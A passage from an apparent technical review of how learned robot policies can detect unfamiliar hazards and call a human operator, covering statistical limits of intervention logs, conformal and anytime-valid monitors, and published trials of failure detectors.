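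The features may omit the hazard even though the camera registers it. Training a network to predict actions does little to preserve details that never affected an action. If nothing in the lower part of the image ever affected an action, the images with and without the pan may produce the same features. The proof above then applies with features in place of observations. A better camera would not help, but different training might. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its features, as Sirius-Fleet does, should preserve more detail, although a network can reconstruct most of a scene well and still lose a small object.

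Finally, the features may retain information about the hazard, but the score may rise too little to reach the threshold, say from 0.05 to 0.12 when the threshold is 0.15. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that the best trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe situations overlap. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, no threshold separates them.

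The score may also measure the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with one detector for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress, and acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure. For example, they don't cover a robot that carries a cup smoothly over hot oil, because it is neither erratic nor stuck.

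Engineers can find which stage is at fault by comparing images, features and scores from a run with the hazard and a run without it, but only if they already know about the hazard.

### How much a record probably leaves out

If conditions stay the same, simple probability gives an idea of what is missing. A hazard that occurs in 1 of every 2,000 episodes is absent from a log of 1,000 episodes with probability

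(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

If a hazard occurs in one of every 2,000 episodes, a designer would need about 6,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A workplace can have many hazards this rare. With 20 independent hazards of the same frequency, about 12 would be missing from a log of 1,000 episodes on average, and the robot would meet one of those 12 roughly once in 165 episodes.

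In practice, nobody knows how many hazards there are or how often they occur. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, avoids the need to know. In the form that *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives, the estimated chance that the next observation is of an unseen type is

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

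Suppose operators' takeovers in 5,000 episodes fall into 30 types, and 6 of these types occurred only once, each in a different episode. Then an estimated 6/5,000 of future episodes, or about 0.12 percent, will contain an unseen type. The reasoning is to compare each logged episode with the other 4,999. In 6 of the 5,000 comparisons, the episode contains a type of takeover that the others don't. Comparing a future episode with the full log is nearly the same test. A fleet that runs 2,000 episodes a day should therefore have two or three a day with a type of takeover that the log doesn't contain.

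The estimate is rough, because a count of 6 could easily have been 3 or 10, which would give 0.06 or 0.20 percent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n for n observations. For 5,000 episodes, that is a typical error of 1.1 percentage points, about nine times the estimate itself. The error here is probably much smaller, since the worst case involves a great many types seen once. But no method gives an estimate whose ratio to the true value approaches 1 as observations accumulate for every possible distribution. If the log contains no type exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even if a hazard with a frequency of 1 in 2,000 has not yet appeared.

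Someone also has to decide what counts as a type. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses distance instead of types and treats a situation as unseen if it lies further than r from every recorded one. If 40 of 5,000 recorded situations have no neighbour within r, the estimated probability that the next situation is unseen is 0.8 percent. This estimate falls if the designer chooses a larger r, because a situation must then differ more from the recorded ones to count as new.

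With takeovers as the types, the estimate also leaves out dangers that operators never notice, such as cracked cups.

Both calculations assume that past and future episodes come independently from the same distribution, so neither is reliable after a change of environment. Suppose the robot moves to a canteen kitchen where one episode in ten involves hot oil. The old log still has 5,000 episodes and 6 types seen once, so the estimate remains 0.12 percent, although the true figure is now at least 10 percent. Retraining the policy can have a similar effect, since a robot that takes a new route to the shelf encounters new situations. The independence assumption can also fail within a log. If all 5,000 episodes took place at the same shelf, they provide much less information about other shelves than 5,000 episodes in different rooms would.

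### When can a robot learn to detect unfamiliar inputs?

OOD detection can respond to such a move without an example of the new danger, provided that the danger looks unfamiliar.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a journal extension of their 2022 conference paper. They call detection *learnable* if an algorithm trained only on familiar data approaches the best available detector as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given family. They prove that no algorithm can do this for all such pairs.

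One obstacle is that the same observation can occur in both ordinary runs and runs with a new hazard. Suppose a blurred image appears in 2 percent of ordinary runs and in half of the runs with a new hazard, and that mistaking either kind of run for the other is equally bad. If the hazard occurs in 1 percent of runs, about 20 percent of runs with a blurred image contain it, so "familiar" is the better answer. If the hazard occurs in 10 percent of runs, about 74 percent of runs with a blurred image contain it, so "new" is better. The training data contain no hazard runs, so they can't show which case applies.

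Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for models that ordinary supervised learning handles well. For standard fully connected networks, if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be any two that don't overlap, detection is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible grey images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has nearly 10,000 digits. The result therefore offers little reassurance about a log of realistic size.

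Fang and colleagues' positive results require additional assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. They say that detection is learnable for images when the new images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. A pan under a familiar shelf is a harder case, because most of the image stays the same. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

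*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. *Uniform* learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every distribution in the family, while *non-uniform* learnability lets the amount depend on the distribution. This change turns several of the negative results into positive ones. A detector may therefore eventually become reliable, but its designer may have no way to tell in advance how much data it needs.

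Ensembles have a further weakness, since their members can agree and still be wrong. For a single action measured in centimetres,

average squared error = variance of the proposals + (mean proposal − right action)²

Suppose five networks propose moving the cup forward by 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 cm, when the right action is to stop. The variance is 0.004, but the second term, the squared error of the mean, is 16. A gate based on variance uses only the first term. The networks share their design and much of their training data, so they may all have learned to ignore the part of the image where the pan is. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* also warns that uncertainty estimates from ensemble disagreement can be overconfident when conditions shift.

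### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold for the score with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of scores. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. If a new successful run is *exchangeable* with the 19, meaning that every ordering of the 20 runs is equally likely, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so the probability of a false alarm during that run is at most 5 percent.

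That 5 percent is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With only 19 runs, the threshold's actual false-alarm rate has about a 14 percent chance of exceeding 10 percent. The guarantee also does not limit misses, so a score made of random noise would satisfy it.

To limit misses, the calibration runs have to be unsafe ones. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use data much like an intervention record. A person watches the robot and stops each run when it becomes unsafe, and the system stores the state at that moment. The simplest version of their method then works as follows:

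1. For each of the N stored states, measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate ε, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold r.
4. Warn whenever the robot comes within r of any stored state.

With N = 25 and ε = 0.20, the position is 26 × 0.80 = 20.8, so r is the 21st smallest distance. The system fails to warn in at most 20 percent of the runs that the person would have stopped. With 25 examples, ε can't go below 1/26, or about 4 percent. A warning counts as a success even if it comes at the moment when the person would have stopped the run, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any time to react. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs early, or labelling a state from several steps before the failure.

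Luo and colleagues also calibrate on unsafe examples. To guarantee a miss rate of 5 percent, their method needs more than 19 of them, and they recommend about 30. A standard statistical bound that holds with 95 percent confidence needs about 600. Their method needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average chance of each miss but allows misses to occur together. They note that this may satisfy an individual driver but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because many cars could miss the same danger at once. In two real driving datasets, they found that the misses were not highly correlated.

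A novel hazard breaks exchangeability. Suppose 30 percent of failures in a new workplace are of a kind the score never flags, and the other 70 percent resemble the old ones. The miss rate is then 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.335, not 0.05. The simplest version of Feldman and colleagues' method is especially likely to miss new hazards, because it warns only near past errors and a new hazard may be far from all of them. They also tested a version that warns when the robot is far from recorded safe states. It has the same guarantee and is better suited to new hazards, but it raised many false alarms.

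Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when the distribution shifts, since most of their experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples. That is reasonable when the failures are simulated, but with a real pan of hot oil, even the first few unsafe examples may cause unacceptable harm.

Two recent monitors for robots that follow written instructions calibrate on successful runs, so their guarantees concern false alarms. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses runs from tasks seen in training. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states that its guarantee assumes exchangeability, and that runs from unseen tasks are unavailable when the threshold is set. For new tasks, it relies on the experimental finding that successful runs have similar scores on seen and unseen tasks. This finding supports using the threshold on new tasks, but it is not a theoretical guarantee and covers only successful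 runs.

### Bounded and gradual shift

A weaker guarantee holds if the shift has a known limit. Let d be the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of failures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The miss rate can rise by at most d, so it is at most ε + d. In the example with 30 percent new failures, d is at most 0.30, so the bound is 0.35, close to the actual miss rate of 0.335. The designer has to know d to use this bound, but can't learn from a record how often unseen hazards will occur.

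For gradual shift, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* updates the threshold while the robot works. The robot puts an interval around its proposed action and asks for help when the interval is wide. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the system updates the interval's width q:

new q = q + (γ/p) · (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the target share of errors, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of getting feedback at that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and feedback at every step, an error widens the interval by 0.09 and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one action in ten falls outside the interval.

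This works for any sequence of situations, exchangeable or not, but it limits only the long-run average. If the difference between the two actions ranges from 0 to 1, the share of errors over T steps differs from α by at most 11/T with these settings. The share is at most 11.1 percent after 1,000 steps, but could be 32 percent after 50. Starting from zero, the interval takes 12 errors in a row to cover the whole range, and the cup may fall at the first error. The paper acknowledges that robots usually work over limited periods. The rule also requires the value of p, which nobody knows for an operator who steps in at will, and it makes no adjustment without feedback.

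### Monitoring at every step

A robot that checks its score continually has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step independently had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a run of 300 steps would have a 95 percent chance of at least one. An *anytime-valid* monitor limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, whenever the run ends. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, built one that needs no calibration runs.

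Their monitor checks a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 outside a region that the designers define as safe. Its expected value at the next step must also be no higher than its current value. If all this holds, the robot's chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. When B comes from training data, the condition on its expected value may fail in new surroundings. To test it, the monitor multiplies together one factor per step:

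M = product of (1 + λ · change in B)

M is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on B rising. Before each step, the system chooses the stake λ using only earlier changes in B, and keeps it small enough that no factor can be negative. If the condition holds, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. If B rises from 0.10 to 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, and λ stays at 5, M is 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.25 = 1.58, so an alarm would need much stronger evidence.

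The guarantee is only that, if the condition on B holds for the robot's actual movements, the probability of an alarm in an episode is at most α, no matter when the episode stops. It applies to each episode separately, so 1,000 episodes with α = 0.05 could still produce 50 false alarms on average. It sets no limit on misses. Cao and colleagues state that a robot may move towards the unsafe region without an alarm if B continues to behave as expected.

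They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with a large pretrained policy, using faults such as rotated movement commands and a constant push on the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left the safe region in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With an automatic stop at each alarm, it left in 19. Some of these remaining exits took only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the monitor to accumulate enough evidence. For these runs, they used a lower threshold early in each episode, which weakens the guarantee. With their settings, this raised the limit on false alarms from the nominal 10 percent to about 27 percent, although no false alarms occurred in the fault-free runs.

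The safe region in this trial was a box around the workspace. The faults were unexpected, but the researchers had defined in advance what counted as danger. If a pan of hot oil stood inside such a box, B would not have to rise as the cup passed over it.

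## Tests on situations the record did not cover

Researchers cannot stage a hazard that nobody has thought of, but they can imitate one. They remove every trace of a known hazard from the training data, then check whether the robot asks for help when it meets that hazard. Most published tests make milder changes, such as a different towel colour or a different task. These tests still show how well a learned score works in conditions that its training data did not cover.

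### What a test should hold out

"New" can mean several things for a robot that has learned to put cups on a shelf:

- A new position: the cup starts 10 cm further to the left.
- A new object or task: the robot has to put a plate in a rack.
- A new danger: a pan of hot oil stands under the shelf.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. If the plate slips out of the gripper, only the object is new, so a detector trained on slipping cups may catch the failure. In the pan example, the cup, the shelf and the movement are all familiar, and only the danger is new. In the HG-DAgger driving tests, only the positions of parked cars changed, and in Lee and colleagues' Diff-DAgger trials, only the starting positions did.

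To remove a hazard from a record, a researcher has to delete every run in which it occurred, from both the training data and the data used to set the threshold. If a log contains 40 takeovers in which an object became wedged, deleting only the takeover marks leaves those 40 runs in the data as normal operation, and the monitor learns that wedging is harmless. If the policy was trained on the corrections in those runs, it needs retraining too, because many monitors use its internal features.

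The test should count misses at a fixed rate of false alarms, such as 5 in every 100 successful runs, because a monitor can avoid misses by asking for help all the time, as ThriftyDAgger nearly did in one of Lee and colleagues' pushing tests. The researcher also has to measure false alarms in the new conditions, since a threshold that gives 5 percent in the old conditions may give far more in the new ones.

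A request also has to come early enough for the person to act on it. Suppose a person can save the cup until 3 seconds after it begins to tilt, and needs 2 seconds to look up and take the controls. The robot then has to ask within 1 second of the start of the tilt. Most scoring rules would still count a request at 1.5 seconds as a detection, even though it comes too late to save the cup.

If a monitor detects a hazard in all of 59 independent runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate for that hazard is below 5 percent. If all the runs take place above the same pan, the result applies only to that one hazard.

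### Failure predictors on unseen tasks

A failure predictor can work on a task it has never seen if failures in different tasks look alike in the data it uses. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, tested this with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the policy on many tasks and mark each whole run as a success or a failure.
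2. At every step, take the numbers in the policy's last layer, just before it produces a movement.
3. Feed them to a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The running total of these outputs is the failure score.
4. Train the small network so that the total stays low in successful runs and rises in failed ones.
5. Set a threshold for each moment of a run, based on the scores of successful runs on familiar tasks.

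A second version replaces the running total with a network with a memory of earlier steps. When the score crosses the threshold, the robot can stop or call a person.

The researchers held out whole tasks at random and repeated the experiment with different selections. They held out three of ten tasks in LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks, and one of four tasks for each of two robots in another simulator, SimplerEnv. On a physical arm they held out three of 13 tasks, which included closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

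The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Policy and setting | Running total: seen tasks | Running total: unseen tasks | With memory: seen tasks | With memory: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 |
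| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| π₀-FAST, physical arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.587 |

In simulation, the running-total version lost little on unseen tasks, falling from 0.814 to 0.780 on average. On the physical arm it fell from 0.868 to 0.642. As a rough estimate for the arm, if the scores of failed and successful runs follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives false alarms on 5 percent of successful runs would catch about 47 percent of failures on seen tasks and about 13 percent on unseen ones. The real scores may be distributed differently. The seen-task figures are slightly inflated because Gu and colleagues chose the detector's settings on the same runs.

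How the robots failed probably explains much of the difference. With π₀-FAST in simulation, runs usually failed because the arm's movements became unstable and it drifted out of view. The policy's internal features in these runs fell in the same region whatever the task. On the physical arm, the features of failed and successful runs did not separate clearly, and Gu and colleagues suggest this was because the failures were too varied. The better simulation results therefore largely show that the detector can recognise a kind of failure it has already seen when it occurs in a new task.

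The thresholds transferred less reliably than the scores. On unseen tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the calibration scores and the scores on the new tasks.

Annotators watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. The detector often warned earlier. With π₀-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40 percent of the failures right after the first step, when nothing could yet have gone wrong. A score that early can reflect only the starting scene, the instruction and the policy's first response to them. The detector learns to warn this early because the training labels mark a failed run as a failure from its first step. Such a warning could help a supervisor decide which robot to watch, but it would not be based on a danger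 that appears halfway through the run. Nobody took over during these runs, so they do not show how many failures the early warnings would have prevented.

### Detectors that learn only from success

A list of failures will always be incomplete, so another approach is to learn what success looks like and treat departures from it as suspect. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores of this kind in a system called FAIL-Detect. The two that did best both come from trained networks:

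- For logpZO, a network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation should end up further from zero, and the score is the squared distance.
- For RND, a network learns to copy the outputs of a second, randomly chosen network on data from successful runs. It has had no practice on other data, so its copying error should rise there.

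Xu and colleagues also tested STAC, one half of the Sentinel monitor from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. Many policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. STAC draws a batch of plans each time and scores how much consecutive batches differ where they overlap. The score rises if one batch moves the cup forward and the next moves it back. Sentinel's other half uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing, and Xu and colleagues left it out to keep the monitor fast.

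In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised one camera by 10 cm during the run, as if someone had bumped it. A physical two-armed robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. It also had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. In another trial, a person pulled the towel while the robot was folding it. The researchers counted this trial as a difficult but familiar case because the demonstrations included some similar recoveries.

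The best score in each case averaged about 76 percent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 percent on the physical robot. These averages are optimistic because a designer has to choose one score before knowing which will do best. The logpZO score was the most consistent, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the physical robot. STAC was the most accurate in four of the 16 simulation comparisons, but it usually detected a failure only after an average successful run would have finished. With 256 plans per batch, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, so the researchers did not run it on the physical robot.

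False alarms were the main problem when the scene changed. Thresholds from familiar successful runs still worked after the camera bump, but in the towel tasks they led most methods to flag too many successful runs, in some cases nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues point out that the robot was often slow or jerky in these runs, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

They also tried thresholds based on successful runs in the changed setting, which reduced the problem. This can work for a towel the robot will use every day, but not for a hazard it meets for the first time, because there are no earlier runs to calibrate on. With the original threshold, the robot might ask for help near a new hazard, but only because it asks in nearly every unusual scene.

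Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera images. This could also lead to misses. When the robot carries a cup over hot oil, its gripper is closed as usual, so a score based mainly on the gripper would not rise.

### Comparisons within one study

The FAIL-Detect trials do not show whether training on interventions would have helped. Liu and colleagues' failure classifier needs examples of failure, so Xu and colleagues left it out and evaluated only the novelty test from Sirius-Fleet. That test was never the most accurate in simulation, and it was the most accurate in one of 12 comparisons on the physical robot.

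Gu and colleagues compared their failure predictor with logpZO and STAC. They adapted logpZO by training one model on successful runs and another on failed runs, then using the difference between the two. The table gives the same ranking score as before, with seen tasks first and unseen tasks second.

| Policy and setting | Failure predictor (running total) | Adapted logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
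| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 / 0.735 | 0.616 / 0.529 | – |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 / 0.804 | 0.915 / 0.831 | 0.831 / 0.853 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 / 0.733 | 0.768 / 0.732 | 0.466 / 0.479 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv | 0.895 / 0.848 | 0.888 / 0.747 | 0.607 / 0.622 |
| π₀-FAST, physical arm | 0.868 / 0.642 | 0.644 / 0.522 | 0.452 / 0.380 |

STAC does not train on any task, and its scores on seen and unseen tasks in simulation are similar. But its usefulness depends heavily on the policy. In simulation, it had the highest unseen-task score of any method for π₀-FAST, yet did no better than guessing for π₀ on the same tasks. These tests used only 10 plans per batch in simulation and a single plan on the physical arm, so the full version might do better. The adapted logpZO was almost as good as the failure predictor, or better, in two simulated settings, but was close to guessing on unseen physical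 tasks.

The Reward-DAgger study by Li and colleagues tests ThriftyDAgger, which learns partly from takeovers, alongside logpZO and the memory version of the *SAFE* detector. However, the detectors that needed training learned from runs of the same simulated task used to test them, and a trained policy replaced the human expert. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a record of interventions makes a detector better or worse under changed conditions.

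Li and colleagues left logpZO and the *SAFE* detector out of their physical trials for practical reasons. Both detectors need fresh runs for retraining or recalibration each time the robot's policy changes, so a policy update alone is a change of conditions for them. Calibration on 20 runs was also highly unstable.

### Deferral when accuracy falls

In learning to defer, the corresponding test is to change the inputs until the classifier becomes less accurate and see whether it defers more. None of the studies discussed here includes this test. Dang and colleagues let their simulated experts' specialities change, and their system mostly adapted. But it received feedback after every decision, whereas a robot that meets a new danger has to decide before any feedback arrives.

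A test has to report accuracy on the inputs that the system keeps as well as the deferral rate, because the same rate can leave many errors or none. Suppose a classifier becomes wrong on 400 of 1,000 inputs after a change, and the system defers 400 inputs. If it defers exactly the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, no classifier errors remain. If it picks the 400 at random, the classifier is wrong on about 240 of the 600 inputs that the system keeps.

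The robot trials show the same difficulty. In the changed towel tasks, the policies succeeded less often and the monitors raised more alarms. But the alarms did not distinguish well between failed and successful runs.

Deferring may no longer be worthwhile if a new operator is less accurate than the one the system learned from. The inputs look the same, so a system with no information about who is on duty will defer as often as before. A researcher could test this by training the system on records from some operators and evaluating it with others, while keeping the inputs fixed.

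### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A correct prediction of failure is useful only if someone can still do something about it. To test this, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every few steps, so that they could return to any of these moments and try different responses. They generated 128,340 alternative continuations from 1,562 runs of two VLAs, including 262 failures.

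One response was to let the policy continue. The other was to run a short script that stops the arm, lowers and releases any object it is holding, pulls the arm back, and returns control to the policy. The researchers called a moment recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing within the original time limit.

The policy OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs on altered versions of familiar tasks. Only 14 of these failures contained a recoverable moment if the policy simply carried on, compared with 34 when the script was also available. With a weakened version of the same policy, however, the script reduced the number from 51 to 41 out of 87 failures.

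Whether an alarm is worth raising therefore depends on the help available. In the *FailPoint-X* experiments, a human operator rescued most attempts that started from restored states near the onset of failure. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the rules for choosing the starting states differed. Still, a person may well succeed where a fixed script does not.

Timing was also a problem. In failures the script could recover from, the median last recoverable step was 64 out of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for a while, did so at step 133 on average in failing runs. The chance to recover often ended so early that, for this policy, an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures.

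Next, the researchers calculated whether stopping the robot at each alarm would save anything. They measured all costs in resets, where a reset means putting the scene back and starting again. A typical successful run takes time worth 0.1 resets. For the monitor of stalled movement, the costs were as follows:

- An alarm in a failing run saves about 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets.
- An alarm in a run that would have succeeded costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again and may then fail.

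One false alarm thus cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. There were about six successful runs for each failed one, and the monitor caught 88 percent of the failures. To avoid a net loss, it could interrupt no more than about 1 percent of the successful runs, but it interrupted 7.25 percent. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would produce a net loss if it interrupted more than about 3 percent of the successful runs.

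A version of the *SAFE* detector did worse on this measure. The researchers set its threshold for 5 percent false alarms, but the false-alarm rate averaged 26.5 percent on test data with three held-out tasks each time. When they instead chose thresholds that minimised cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data. On a weakened policy that failed in about a third of its runs, the *SAFE*-style detector did reduce cost slightly in some tests, because there were more failures to catch.

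These calculations include time and resets but no damage. Every failure in the trials was a run that reached the time limit. If the formula also included damage, and each failure caused damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, the monitor of stalled movement would break even at its actual false-alarm rate, provided that each alarm in a failing run came in time to prevent that damage. Spilled hot oil would be far worse, so a much higher false-alarm rate could be acceptable.

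The study also shows how a detection score can mislead. Failed runs always lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated them perfectly from successful ones. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted the stalled-movement monitor to the early part of each run, its ranking score fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Gu and colleagues had avoided this problem in their LIBERO tests by comparing all runs of a task at the same moment.

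### General-purpose models as monitors

A large pretrained model might recognise a danger that is missing from the robot's record. It may have learned from unrelated text and images that hot oil burns people, even if no operator ever intervened near a pan. Such models are therefore worth trying as monitors, though the available trials test them on ordinary failures.

The progress model in Reward-DAgger is one such monitor. Li and colleagues chose the gate's settings on four simulated tasks and then tested them on two new ones. Balanced accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the first new task and 0.4 points higher on the second than with settings tuned for that task. The choice of tuning tasks still mattered, since leaving one of the four out lowered accuracy on the first new task by 11 points. A different progress model gave similar results in a test on two tasks. All of these tests concern failures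 that show up as lost or stalled progress.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, tried a more general monitor for their entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on long simulated household tasks. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol received one image per second from each of three cameras and wrote notes on the robot's progress. If the robot stopped making progress, for example because it kept missing the same grasp or had fallen over, Sol wrote instructions for another model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra then controlled the robot for at most 900 actions, or 30 seconds at the simulator's rate, before returning control to the policy. Astra could take over up to three times per run.

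At first, Sol considered the last 10 seconds of a run. This was too short for failures that developed slowly, so the researchers extended it to 30 seconds, with a review every 10 seconds. The system might therefore call a person several seconds after a failure had become clear, because it had to wait for the next review.

The researchers found no gain they could attribute to the interventions, and they did not submit the system. On one task, two monitored runs met an average of 67 percent of the goal conditions, compared with 17 percent for the policy alone. But Astra never took control in one of those runs, so chance may explain much of the difference.

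They also gave Sol a file of comments on the policy's earlier failures, which resembles a record of past problems. They had to keep removing entries because the policy stopped making its early mistakes. With these comments, the system scored zero on all eight attempts at two tasks, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors. The policy alone also scored zero on both tasks.

These results show very little about general-purpose monitors. A system with a 20 percent chance of scoring on each attempt would still score zero in all eight about 17 percent of the time. The researchers also explain that after each recovery, control went back to a policy that could not do the precise final step. Even a well-timed alarm would then have failed. On 14 other tasks, chosen partly because Astra had done well on them in practice, Astra controlled the robot from start to finish and met 64 percent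 of the goal conditions on average, compared with 11 percent for the policy. For some tasks, then, the policy's ability may limit the result more than the monitor's timing does. Evaluating the monitor itself would require data on its misses, false alarms and warning times over many runs, which this trial does not provide.

### Holding out a type of intervention

The movement faults in the trial by Cao and colleagues are closer to a new danger than a green towel is, but the researchers had specified the unsafe region in advance.

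None of the studies in the table below holds out a type of intervention. To do so, a researcher would sort takeovers by cause, such as slips, wedged objects, collisions and people coming too close. The researcher would then train and calibrate the gate without any runs of one type, test it on that type, and repeat this for each of the others. This requires a log that records why each takeover happened, as Gao and colleagues recommend.

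Researchers can run the test safely by using a stand-in for the hazard. A pan of cold water, for example, looks much like a pan of hot oil to a camera, and the supervisor can treat it as hot. The researchers could count how often the robot asks for help, and how often a person busy with something else can then take over in time.

| Study | What was new in the test | What the detector learned from | Result | Human takeover tested? |
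|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Whole tasks | Successful and failed runs of other tasks | Ranking score on a physical arm fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones | No |
| Gu and colleagues, testing STAC from Sentinel | Whole tasks | No training; compares successive plans | Ranking score from 0.479 to 0.853 on unseen simulated tasks | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Camera position, towel colour, crumpled towel with a spatula | Successful runs only | Balanced accuracy of about 75% with the best score in each case; many false alarms on towel tasks | No |
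| Li and colleagues (Reward-DAgger) | Tasks not used to set the gate | Pretrained progress model; settings from four simulated tasks | Balanced accuracy changed by −1.3 and +0.4 points on two new simulated tasks | Yes, on physical tasks, to collect corrections |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, testing a *SAFE*-style detector | Three tasks each time | Successful and failed runs of other tasks | 26.5% false alarms with a target of 5% | No; script and calculated resets |
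| Larchenko and colleagues | No hazard deliberately held out | General pretraining; in some runs, comments on past failures | No gain attributable to interventions | No; another model took over |
| Cao and colleagues | Faults in the robot's movement | Safety measure learned before the test | Exits from the safe region fell from 83 to 19 in 180 faulty runs | No; automatic stop |
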